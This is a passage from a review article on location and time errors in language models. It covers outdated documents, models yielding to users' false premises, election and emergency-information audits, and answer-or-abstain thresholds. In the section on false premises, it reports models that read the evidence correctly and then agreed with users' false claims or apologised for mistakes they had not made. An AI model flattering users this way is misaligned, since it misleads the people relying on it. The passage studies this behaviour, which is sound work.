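Two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most 2.3 points on the 128 Wikipedia pages. Reasoning may be part of the explanation, because turning it on reduced the loss for the open-weight Qwen 3.5 from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Oh and colleagues could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of general strength in the two stronger models, because neither can run without reasoning.

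The study also does not show how often real systems make this mistake. The researchers assigned the collection dates themselves, and accuracy fell sharply only when those dates were close to the date in the question. When the dates were months later, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points. A real system could make the mistake if someone asks about today and it fetches an old copy of a page today after saving a newer copy yesterday. A program that knows the revision dates can prevent this by passing only the latest suitable version to the model.

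### Ignoring supplied evidence

To test one of the safeguards, Chen and colleagues stated the true share of damaged buildings in the prompt, which meant zero for an intact area. Including the place and month still raised false alarms by 6.6 points.

This result is slightly less serious than it sounds, because a model that overruled the figure was not always disobeying its instructions. The prompts presented the figure as an automated tool's estimate. One version included an instruction to weigh it against the image, and another included a warning that such tools can be unreliable and an instruction to use the model's own judgment and knowledge of the location. Still, the result shows that even a perfect tool does not guarantee a correct answer if a model decides the final answer. Where a program can compute the answer, reporting its figure directly is safer.

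Earlier studies disagreed about how often models ignore a text that contradicts their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares a 2021 study in which models kept their own answer about 47% of the time with a 2024 study in which they followed the text about 96% of the time. The 2021 study replaced one name in an existing passage, which left the other details inconsistent with the new name. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The paper argues that this difference in quality explains most of the gap.

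New tests support the view that current models rarely ignore a simple statement. The tests used 450 questions, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. When the prompt contained one false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models followed false statements about well-known facts less often than those about obscure ones.

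The instruction in the prompt mattered even more. When it told models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A developer who wants a model to use a supplied map record should therefore tell it to, but that instruction also makes it more likely to repeat an error in the record.

Supplied text may be less effective at correcting a model's answers about facts that change than about fixed facts, such as who directed a film. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to follow supplied text when a fact was of a kind that changes over time or that people dispute. The kind of fact predicted this better than the popularity of its subject did. If this also holds for current models, they will be more likely to ignore supplied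 records on questions about opening hours or officeholders, where those records are most likely to be better than memory. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but very few of the facts in that test were likely to change.

### Accepting a user's false premise

A model can read the evidence correctly and still abandon it when a user contradicts it. Perez tested this on three places, using the computed neighbourhood summaries described in the previous section. Each conversation had two questions about the summary, then a third that contained a false statement.

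- In Chicago, the summary listed 119 points of interest and no supermarket. The user praised the supermarkets within an easy walk.
- In Paris, it gave a density of about 26,800 residents per square kilometre. The user called the area one of the city's calmer, lower-density corners.
- In Hanoi, it gave 7,131 residents in 0.18 square kilometres. The user said that hardly anyone lived there.

Perez ran every conversation ten times with different random seeds, which change the model's random choices between tokens. An answer scored 1 if it rejected the false statement and cited the summary, 0.5 if it hedged or gave no evidence, and 0 if it accepted the statement. The maximum total score over the three cities was 30. The 16 configurations came from 11 open-weight models, some tested both with and without reasoning.

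| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 12 | 22.5–23 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.7–14 | 10–20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1–8 | 2–6.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1–12 | 1–4 |

A model's family and generation mattered more than its size. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored higher than a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion, and a Gemma 4 model of the same size as the Gemma 3 model scored about six times as high as it did. Reasoning made answers take 2.6 to 4.6 times as long without consistently improving scores. It raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 10 to 14 but lowered the largest one's from 20.5 to 17.5.

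Models that read the summary accurately could still be swayed by the user. The 8-billion-parameter Llama stated in its first two answers that the Chicago summary listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's claims about supermarkets in eight of ten runs. The largest Gemma 3 model read the same summary accurately but apologised in six of ten runs for a mistake it had not made.

Models scored highest at resisting the Chicago statement (65% of the maximum), followed by the Paris one (43%) and the Hanoi one (14%). A missing supermarket is easy to check against a list, whereas the Hanoi statement mixed a truth with a falsehood, since the Old Quarter is full of shops and tourists. The summary also included a true but general caution that commercial districts can have very few residents. Many models mistook this for a description of the Old Quarter and used it to support the user.

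Perez concludes that prior beliefs about famous places override the data. That may be true for Hanoi, but the user made the false claim in every case, so the models may have been agreeing with the user. Putting the claim in a document, or having the user make the same claim about an unknown town, would help separate these explanations. Perez tested no proprietary models and none with more than 14 billion parameters, and ran every model in a compressed form that may affect some more than others. An AI model labelled most of the answers, and it agreed with the human annotator less closely on the third question (kappa 0.62) than on the first (0.72).

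Zhang and Wang tested whether five models could use a photograph to detect false claims about where it was taken. A delivery company, for example, might ask a model to confirm that a driver took a photograph at the drop-off. The models had to decide whether each image came from within 150 metres of a stated place. Their score, d′, measures how well a judge separates true claims from false ones, with 0 equivalent to guessing. No model reached a d′ of 1 at the precision such a company would need. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right about 69% of the time. The models reported at least 80% confidence for 83.8% of the false claims they accepted.

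### Documents from the wrong period

An accurate document can also supply a false premise if it describes a different time from the one in the question. *MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs. A question might pair a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi with a text about his current club, and ask which club he played for on a past date. Other questions asked about the present and came with a text about the past.

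The table shows how often each model gave the answer from the wrong period, in percent, first without the text and then with it.

| Model | Question about the past, newer text | Question about the present, older text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 → 7.9 | 6.0 → 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 5.7 → 8.8 | 8.0 → 12.2 |
| LLaVA-Next, 7 billion | 7.8 → 52.4 | 12.5 → 57.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 5.5 → 64.7 | 12.2 → 77.2 |

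The two small models mostly copied the text. This lowered their accuracy less than one might expect from the table, because many of their answers were already wrong. With the newer text, for example, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from about 32% to 18%. The accuracy of the two larger models hardly changed. All the models in the study date from 2023 to 2025, and the questions were about well-documented subjects such as athletes, companies and heads of government.

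Even a stronger model may still be misled if the only document it receives is outdated. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which official advice or rules had been reversed. They gave models a document stating the old position and counted how often it changed an answer that the model had got right without the document.

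In one comparison, an outdated document led a Llama model to change 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model to change 37% when the prompt was neutral. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated one.

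Stating when the old advice stopped applying was the remedy that worked best. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and asked about each as of two dates, one while the old document was still valid and one after it had been replaced, using the same document both times. Given only the dates, models changed their answers little. When the prompt stated when the document stopped being valid, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

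A record of a clinic's winter hours would therefore be safer with "valid until 31 March" than with only its publication date, though someone has to know the end date. The test also offered models only two answers, the old one and the new one, and did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may infer more from an ordinary date.

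## Errors of place and time observed in systems people use

Ahmed and colleagues gave models outdated documents on purpose. Chatbots that search the web can find such documents themselves, and several organisations have checked their answers, but few count errors of place or time separately. The clearest figure comes from a test of election answers in June 2026, in which 6% of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions were outdated.

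### News answers that were months or years old

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The EBU lists outdated facts among the most common problems, but the 20% also includes altered quotations and other false statements, so it doesn't measure outdated facts alone.

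When broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one test. Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot named Francis even though the same answer gave the date of his death. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of its part in the audit, notes that Friedrich Merz had taken office a month earlier.

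Some answers relied on old sources. When asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. Other answers treated past events as still to come. Six months after Donald Trump's re-election, Gemini and ChatGPT described it as a possibility.

The systems did badly on questions about changing facts. Excluding problems with sourcing, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises for days, so articles from different days give different figures that were all correct when published. Questions can be difficult for other reasons too, since 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator had a significant problem.

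The BBC had run a smaller audit six months earlier. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% between the two audits. The samples had 362 and 237 answers, so chance could explain a drop of that size, and the BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of three of the four products.

Chatbots can repeat false claims even after a correction has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. The test covered false claims in general, including ones about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes, and did not focus on dates and places.

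### Old deadlines and a wrong Election Day

Answers to questions about voting in the United States depend on both place and time, because the rules differ between states and change between elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, is the most detailed test of such questions before the 2026 midterms. In June 2026 the researchers asked six models about voting in ten states, with web search available. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions and five that contained a false or misleading claim, and they asked each one in English and in Spanish. This produced 2,400 answers, including 900 in English to ordinary questions.

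Analysts checked the model's answers to ordinary questions against reference answers from official sources. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. Outdated answers presented an earlier election's dates or a superseded law as current. Invented deadlines counted as "wrong", so between 6% and 12% of the English answers contained false information about time. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

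The outdated answers had different causes. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers and referred to 2024 election dates 15 times. One would expect these errors from a model that defaults to an old year, a pattern van Adrichem and colleagues found. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November.

Five of the six models gave an outdated answer to a question about Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot does not match the one on file. They said these voters had five business days after the election to confirm their identity, which had been the rule, but for 2026 the limit was five calendar days. For the election on Tuesday 3 November, the old rule gives a deadline of 10 November and the new one gives 8 November, so a voter who relied on the old rule could be two days late. Accuracy on Arizona questions was similar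 across models, which de la Fuente and colleagues take as a sign that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which points to differences between the models.

One of the Ohio questions was whether someone who had missed the deadline for updating their address could still vote. The answer depends on where the voter now lives and on which date has passed. Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong, and models often gave incorrect instructions about which polling place to use.

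Models did much worse when they cited no sources, probably because they had not searched. Only a third of those answers were complete. But searching was not enough to ensure accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate answers with the fewest citations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was second in accuracy with the most citations.

A second study collected answers closer to the election. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) covered the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead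 a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could register too late.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that some of the answers came through Claude's programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with answers from the website and found them similar.

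### An address and the wrong district

Election tests also contain the best evidence of errors of place. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name the congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one. About 11% of all the guides therefore gave a wrong district and 41% gave the right one.

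Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, presents the 48% as an error rate, but a guide that names no district is incomplete rather than false. Counting only wrong districts changes the ranking of the systems. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often because they usually named no district, while Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were each wrong for more than a fifth of addresses.

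An address does not include the district, so finding the district requires matching the address to a map of boundaries. A chatbot that searches for text about the area may find a page about a neighboring district, much as the search in the Vienna study returned incidents on the wrong lines.

One mistake of this kind can lead to others. For an address in Maryland's 4th district, AI Mode named the 5th, then described Steny Hoyer as defending the seat against an unnamed Republican, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Even if the answer had listed the current candidates, the voter would still have been reading about the wrong race.

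ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, repeating an error from the small website it cited. Much of the site's content was labelled as AI-generated. The site's owner told the *Post* that he was "just a guy with a laptop" and corrected the page.

Chatbots are safer when a question clearly cannot be answered without more information. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries with questions such as where the closest polling place is in a given state. That question included no address, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers to it, compared with 33.6% of its answers to other questions. The question therefore tests whether a chatbot refers people to an official lookup service, and is a poor test of whether it knows where polling places are.

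In autumn 2025, States United found verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. CyberScoop reported that these included false guidance about polling places. A second round in early 2026 found no such errors in either system's answers. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the second round covered three states instead of six. Google had also begun to replace its written summaries with lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be false. At least 79 of the second round's 402 responses were such lists.

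The table compares the election tests.

| Test | Answers from | Systems | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 2 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 2 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | 6 | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
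| Schaul and Duncan | 2026 | 6 | Wrong congressional district | 11% |
| Dewey Square Group, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | 7 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

These rates do not form a trend, because the questions and scoring differ. Chatbots have very likely improved since early 2024, when election officials and AI researchers tested five models. The testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that chatbots were prone to sending voters to polling places that did not exist. Most errors of place in the *Post*'s test were subtler, because the districts were real but matched to the wrong addresses.

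### From audit scores to errors in use

An audit measures how often chatbots fail its questions, not how often they mislead people. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules there had changed recently or were in dispute, and they warn against applying the results to the whole country. The *Post* covered every county, but with roughly one guide per county, an address in a county of a thousand people may count as much as one in Los Angeles. The audits also mostly used single questions with no history, whereas voters ask follow-up questions and chatbots may know from earlier conversations where a voter lives.

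It is also unclear how many people ask AI for election information. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot for this. Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI for it. The surveys may have defined AI use differently, since many people read the AI summary above ordinary search results without opening a chatbot. Anthropic reported that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September, but that figure excludes questions about where and when to vote.

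Even a good estimate would soon be out of date. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after the *Post* contacted them, and Amazon then paused the feature. OpenAI and Anthropic also arranged to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and the answers from June may not fully reflect that change. The *Post* still found serious errors after both companies announced these arrangements.

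These audits show that chatbots gave answers that could lead someone to lose their vote, but none tracked voters to see whether that happened. A wrong answer does harm only if the person relies on it without checking. Many of the guides included a warning or a link to an official site, though often below a long and partly wrong answer.

### A tsunami warning and ballot deadlines

Incidents are closer to actual use, but they become public because someone noticed a mistake. On 29 July 2025, at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, writes that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii by 2:43 p.m. The center expected waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours.

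The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrote that the center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe. The warning actually remained in force until after 10:30 p.m., and waves reached the islands in the evening. Four minutes after the false claim, Grok gave another user the correct answer that evacuations were going on.

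A tester could have found Grok right or wrong within the same five minutes, so a single check would have revealed little. The documented consequence is anger from users, though someone who believed the false answer could also have gone back to the shore. Nobody has counted how many correct answers Grok gave that day.

The Associated Press article *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok* (Fernando, 2024) reported an earlier case that involved only dates. Five states had asked Musk to correct the chatbot because it was spreading false ballot deadlines. States run US elections, so they were well placed to identify the error. A false deadline may persuade people that it is too late to act, but their complaint does not establish that anyone gave up.

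The New York attorney general's office tested several chatbots on questions such as where to vote and frequently got inaccurate answers. Newsday reports that the office had also received calls from voters, which suggests that some wrong answers had reached the public.

### Emergency alerts written with AI

An emergency alert has to identify the right area and hours, and any mistake reaches every recipient. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias had come ashore on the Gulf Coast. A local emergency manager published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where the storm might bring a "sting jet" of high winds to the Alabama coast.

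Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about the graphic from a meteorologist. She told Bittle that the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in that county, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". This is a second-hand account of one graphic, which could have caused harm but is not documented to have done so. The mechanism is still plausible, because a request to stress the danger in one county gives a model a place to emphasise but no wind forecast. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a disaster's name similarly drew simulated rescue teams to intact sites.

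One argument for using AI to write emergency alerts is that people do it badly. Bittle writes that most emergency managers are not very good at sending alerts and communicating quickly. They use jargon that the public may not understand and leave out information. Vague or late alerts can also put people in danger, so AI-written alerts should be compared with the ones managers write now. Most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts Bittle refers to think its use is already widespread, so a ban may mostly hide the practice from anyone who could check the results.

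These arguments concern different parts of an alert. Models are good at plain wording, which managers struggle with, while the Alabama error was in the location of the danger. A manager could copy the area and times from the official warning and let a model draft the sentences. Someone would still have to compare the draft with the warning, because rewriting can make important details vague. "Until 6 p.m. east of the river" might become "this evening near the river", which is easier to read, but people could no longer tell from it whether they need to leave.

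## The argument for adding context where mistakes are costly

Wrong ballot deadlines and misplaced storm warnings illustrate a general argument about questions that give a model little more than a place name or a date. The argument has four premises.

1. A place name or a date alone often does not determine the answer.
2. When the rest is missing, a model fills the gap from parametric knowledge.
3. Users cannot easily tell a plausible place or date from a true one.
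4. In some domains, a wrong answer costs far more than no answer.

The conclusion is that systems used in those domains should supply the missing context or decline to answer. That conclusion also depends on context making answers more accurate, which only some kinds of context do.

### Objections and replies

One could object to the first premise on the grounds that most questions are complete as they stand. Zhang and Choi estimate that 16.5% of questions in NQ-Open depend on place or time, which implies that more than four in five have the same answer wherever and whenever someone asks them. But questions about clinics, polling places and evacuation orders depend on place and time much more often than general questions do. Even a complete question also doesn't give the model the facts it needs to answer. The questions in *LimoBench* named their places or gave coordinates, but the best model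 without tools scored only 12.0%.

The second premise still applies now that many chatbots search the web, although searching reduces the problem. A model still has to respond when the search finds nothing conclusive, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests reward guessing in that case too. A newer version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports asking three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, and none asked for more context. Models do not always guess, though. When States United asked ChatGPT for the closest polling place without giving an address, it usually mentioned an official website.

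One objection to the third premise is that a user who doubts an address can look it up. But the user needs a reason to doubt it, and a model's stated confidence may not provide one. Chen and colleagues found that when a place and date led models to report damage that was not there, the median stated confidence was 85 out of 100, compared with 90 for correct reports of damage.

Subramanian and Jain (2026), in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, argue that non-experts find spatial errors harder to catch than other factual errors. (A GIS, or geographic information system, is software for storing and analysing map data.) They write that a confidently described route shows no sign of being unreliable, unlike an obviously wrong date or name. The contrast with dates seems overstated, since a ballot deadline that is two days late looks as plausible as the right one. None of these studies tested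 whether users can spot the errors, so this premise has the least direct evidence of the four.

The fourth premise is hard to apply because withholding an answer can also do harm. Someone who asks whether to leave before a tsunami arrives may be better off with an answer that is right nine times in ten than with none. Nobody can calculate the harm exactly, either. Kalai and colleagues call it impractical to match a penalty to real-world harm, since the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. But rough estimates are enough for many decisions. For example, a wrong capacity limit for an elevator is clearly worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A system can also usually do something other than answer or say nothing, such as ask where the user is or link to the official warning.

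The most serious objection to adding context is that it can make answers worse. Naming the site of a past disaster made models report more damage in images of intact buildings, and outdated documents made models abandon correct answers. The conclusion should therefore be limited to adding facts or computed results that settle the answer, not only a place name or a date.

### When to answer and when to abstain

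Suppose a right answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c, and silence is worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of answering is

pb − (1 − p)c.

Answering is better than silence when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c, so the system should answer only when

p > c/(b + c).

If the harm from a wrong answer is nine times the benefit of a right one (c = 9b), the threshold is 90%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit (c = 99b), the threshold is 99%. The table shows the expected value of answering at three accuracies from *LimoBench*.

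| Chance of being right | Value if c = 9b | Value if c = 99b |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (best model without tools) | −7.80b | −87.00b |
| 95.8% (GPT-6 Luna with map tools, everyday wording) | +0.58b | −3.20b |
| 99.3% (GPT-6 Luna with map tools, plain wording) | +0.93b | +0.30b |

Without tools, the model should not answer in either case. With tools, it should answer both kinds of question when mistakes are less harmful, but only the plainly worded ones when mistakes are more harmful.

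These accuracies are only illustrations. They include partial credit for lists, and the 95.8% comes from 12 questions asked three times each, so one more wrong answer would lower it by almost three points. To show with 95% confidence that a system is above a 99% threshold, it has to be tested on about 300 independent questions, even if it answers all of them correctly. For a 90% threshold, about 30 are enough.

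An average can also hide differences between types of questions. GPT-6 Luna scored 100% on routes but 97.2% on finding pairs of nearby places. If we treat these scores as probabilities and c = 99b, the system should answer questions about routes and abstain on those about pairs of nearby places, even though its overall average of 99.3% is above the threshold.

The value of p must also account for every step of the answer. For "Is the nearest clinic open now?", the system has to identify the right place, identify the right time, find the right hours and compare the time with those hours correctly. If each of these four steps is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right only 88.5% of the time, which is below even the 90% threshold.

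If silence has a nonzero value v, the threshold becomes (c + v)/(b + c). When silence is itself harmful, as in an emergency, v is negative and the threshold falls. With c = 9b and v = −4b, it is 50%. When the system can refer the user to a reliable official source, v is positive and the threshold rises. With the same c, it is 95% if the referral is worth half as much as a right answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

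This rule is much older than language models, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to work by Chow from 1970. Kalai and colleagues apply it to tests of language models by stating the penalty for errors in each question. With one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", a confidence threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The case c = 9b is their threshold of 0.9, with a penalty of 9. (Their 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 version has it.)

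Stating the penalty for errors lets one model suit different uses. The model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and a test can reward both behaviors. A developer could put the same kind of instruction in the prompt of a system that answers questions about evacuation routes.

But models do not reliably follow such instructions. Kalai and colleagues tested theirs on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to Moon, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

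Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. The researchers then had a program apply the correct threshold for abstaining to each model's stated confidence, which improved the results of all ten models on a set of very hard questions. A model that never answered would have scored zero, but with penalties of 10 or more, all ten still scored below that, some only slightly, because their stated confidence was too high.

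Moon's experiments separate the effect of offering abstention from the effect of stating a threshold. They used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training. At a threshold of 0.75, telling a model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. A developer who saw only the high abstention rate might wrongly conclude that the models were adjusting to the stakes.

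Some evidence points the other way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that a model's confidence influences whether it abstains. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow a stated threshold without help from another program. Such training can be fragile, though. Moon trained a model to abstain according to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

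For now, applying the threshold outside the model is safer. Moon also tested this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, then using questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability. A program withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 4% at 0.9, as it should. But when Moon applied a conversion based on one set of questions to another set, the system could do worse than if it had never answered. A deployer who sets a threshold using questions about New York should therefore test it again before using it for Kabul.

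A stated penalty for errors also doesn't help a model identify which Newport the user means. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of an error, because the prompt lacks the information needed to judge the answer. A model may assign 99% confidence to a clinic's hours and still have the wrong town, so a system has to establish the place and time before its confidence in the rest of the answer is much use.

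### What useful context contains

The table shows what a program could give a model along with the question about the nearest clinic.

| Item | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved place identifier | The map's identifier for one clinic in Newport, Rhode Island | Using the hours of a clinic in Newport, Wales |
| Time zone | US Eastern Time | Comparing the closing time with the wrong clock |
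| Period of validity | 1 November 2026 to 31 March 2027 | Applying the winter hours in April |
| Source and its date | The clinic's website, revised on 28 October 2026 | Trusting an old directory |
| Computed quantities | 1.2 km away, open now, closes in 20 minutes | Mistakes in comparing distances or times |

A resolved identifier, like the ones the tools in *LimoBench* return, points to one database entry, whereas a name may match several. With an identifier, the model also doesn't have to copy a building's outline, which may be long.

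The time zone has to be explicit because even a state's name may not determine it. Most of Indiana uses Eastern Time, but some counties use Central Time. Naming the zone is also safer than giving a fixed offset from Coordinated Universal Time, because the offset changes with daylight saving time.

The date of a source doesn't establish the period in which its information is valid. A page revised yesterday may list hours that start next month, and an old page may still be correct. The end date of the period should be explicit, as tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed. The date the software fetched the page is better left out because it can mislead a model.

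Computed quantities are safest when the program puts them directly into the answer. Answers that give statistics about an area also need to state the boundary used. Subramanian and Jain give the example of a planner who asks which neighbourhoods lack a service. The ranking of neighbourhoods may change if the software groups the same households by census tract instead of by smaller blocks, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Subramanian and Jain recommend stating the unit and, for important decisions, checking whether the result holds with another one.

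### Privacy, expense and bad records

A system has to collect a user's location to supply it, and location data reveal more than people may intend. Subramanian and Jain note that someone who shares GPS records for fitness tracking also reveals where they live and work. In 2018, a map of combined activity from the fitness app Strava exposed the locations of military bases, although no user had meant to reveal them.

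Logs kept for safety can add to the privacy risk. To find out why a system gave a wrong route, an investigator needs to see the requests the model sent to the map and the results it received. But those logs can also show where the user went. Subramanian and Jain favour storing less precise locations or restricting access to the logs, but they know of no test of how well either measure withstands a determined attacker.

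A system can reduce the risk by collecting only what the question requires. A neighbourhood may be enough to find a clinic, but finding a congressional district can require a full address. In that case, a separate program can look up the district and give the model only its number, so the address doesn't have to enter the prompt.

The direct expense is small compared with the harm from a serious error. Map tools added about 0.023 cents per question for GPT-6 Luna. If c = 9b, they raised the system's value from 0 to 0.93b, because without them the model should not answer. The tools are therefore worth using if a right answer is worth more than about 0.025 cents. On the questions with everyday wording, high reasoning effort cost another 0.054 cents per question and raised the score from 95.8% to 100%. If c = 99b, that improvement would turn a harmful system into a useful one, though 36 answers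 are too few to be sure of it. These figures exclude the cost of running the service and keeping its data current, which may be much higher.

Incomplete maps cause an error that is easy to miss. If volunteers have not added a village's only clinic to OpenStreetMap, a search of the map correctly returns no results, and the model may tell the user that there is no clinic. The tool should distinguish "none recorded" from "none exists", and so should the model's answer.

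An outdated record can also create false confidence, because an answer that cites a source looks more reliable than a guess. Suppose 5% of the opening hours in a database are wrong. A model that uses the database perfectly will be right at most 95% of the time, which is too low if c = 99b. The deployer can't learn the error rate from the model's confidence and has to estimate it by checking a sample of records, for example by calling the clinics.

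### Checking answers against map data

A program could also check an answer after the model writes it. It would split the answer into claims, such as "the clinic is on Mill Street" and "it is 1.2 kilometres away", match each place to an entry on the map and query the map to test each claim. This applies the definition by Liu and colleagues, with a dated map as the reference world. A claim about a place missing from the map would therefore remain unknown.

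In a September 2026 review, Subramanian and Jain found that methods for checking spatial claims against map data were "largely absent" from the literature they reviewed. They call the lack of spatial research on hallucination and robustness the most significant gap they identified. They propose requiring models to call a map tool instead of stating spatial facts from memory, and to refuse to answer when the data are insufficient. They found no field test of either control in a working system.

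Their finding is about a limited body of work. They reviewed publications from January 2020 to January 2026 and did not try to cover every study. Of their 52 main sources, 13 are older foundational works on geographic data and nine are policy documents, which leaves 30 other sources.

Two studies from November 2026 partly fill the gap. *LimoBench* provides strong evidence for the first control, since calling map tools nearly eliminated errors on its questions. But it compares answers with a prepared key and does not check the claims in a live conversation. All its questions also have answers, so it does not test refusal. (MapEval had included some unanswerable questions in 2025, but it was also a benchmark rather than a field test.)

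Chen and colleagues' experiments show that a model can override even a perfectly accurate figure, so a checking program must be able to block or correct the answer. Neither study tests a system that does this for claims about real places, so on this evidence the main gap that Subramanian and Jain identify remains open.

### Swapping the place or the date

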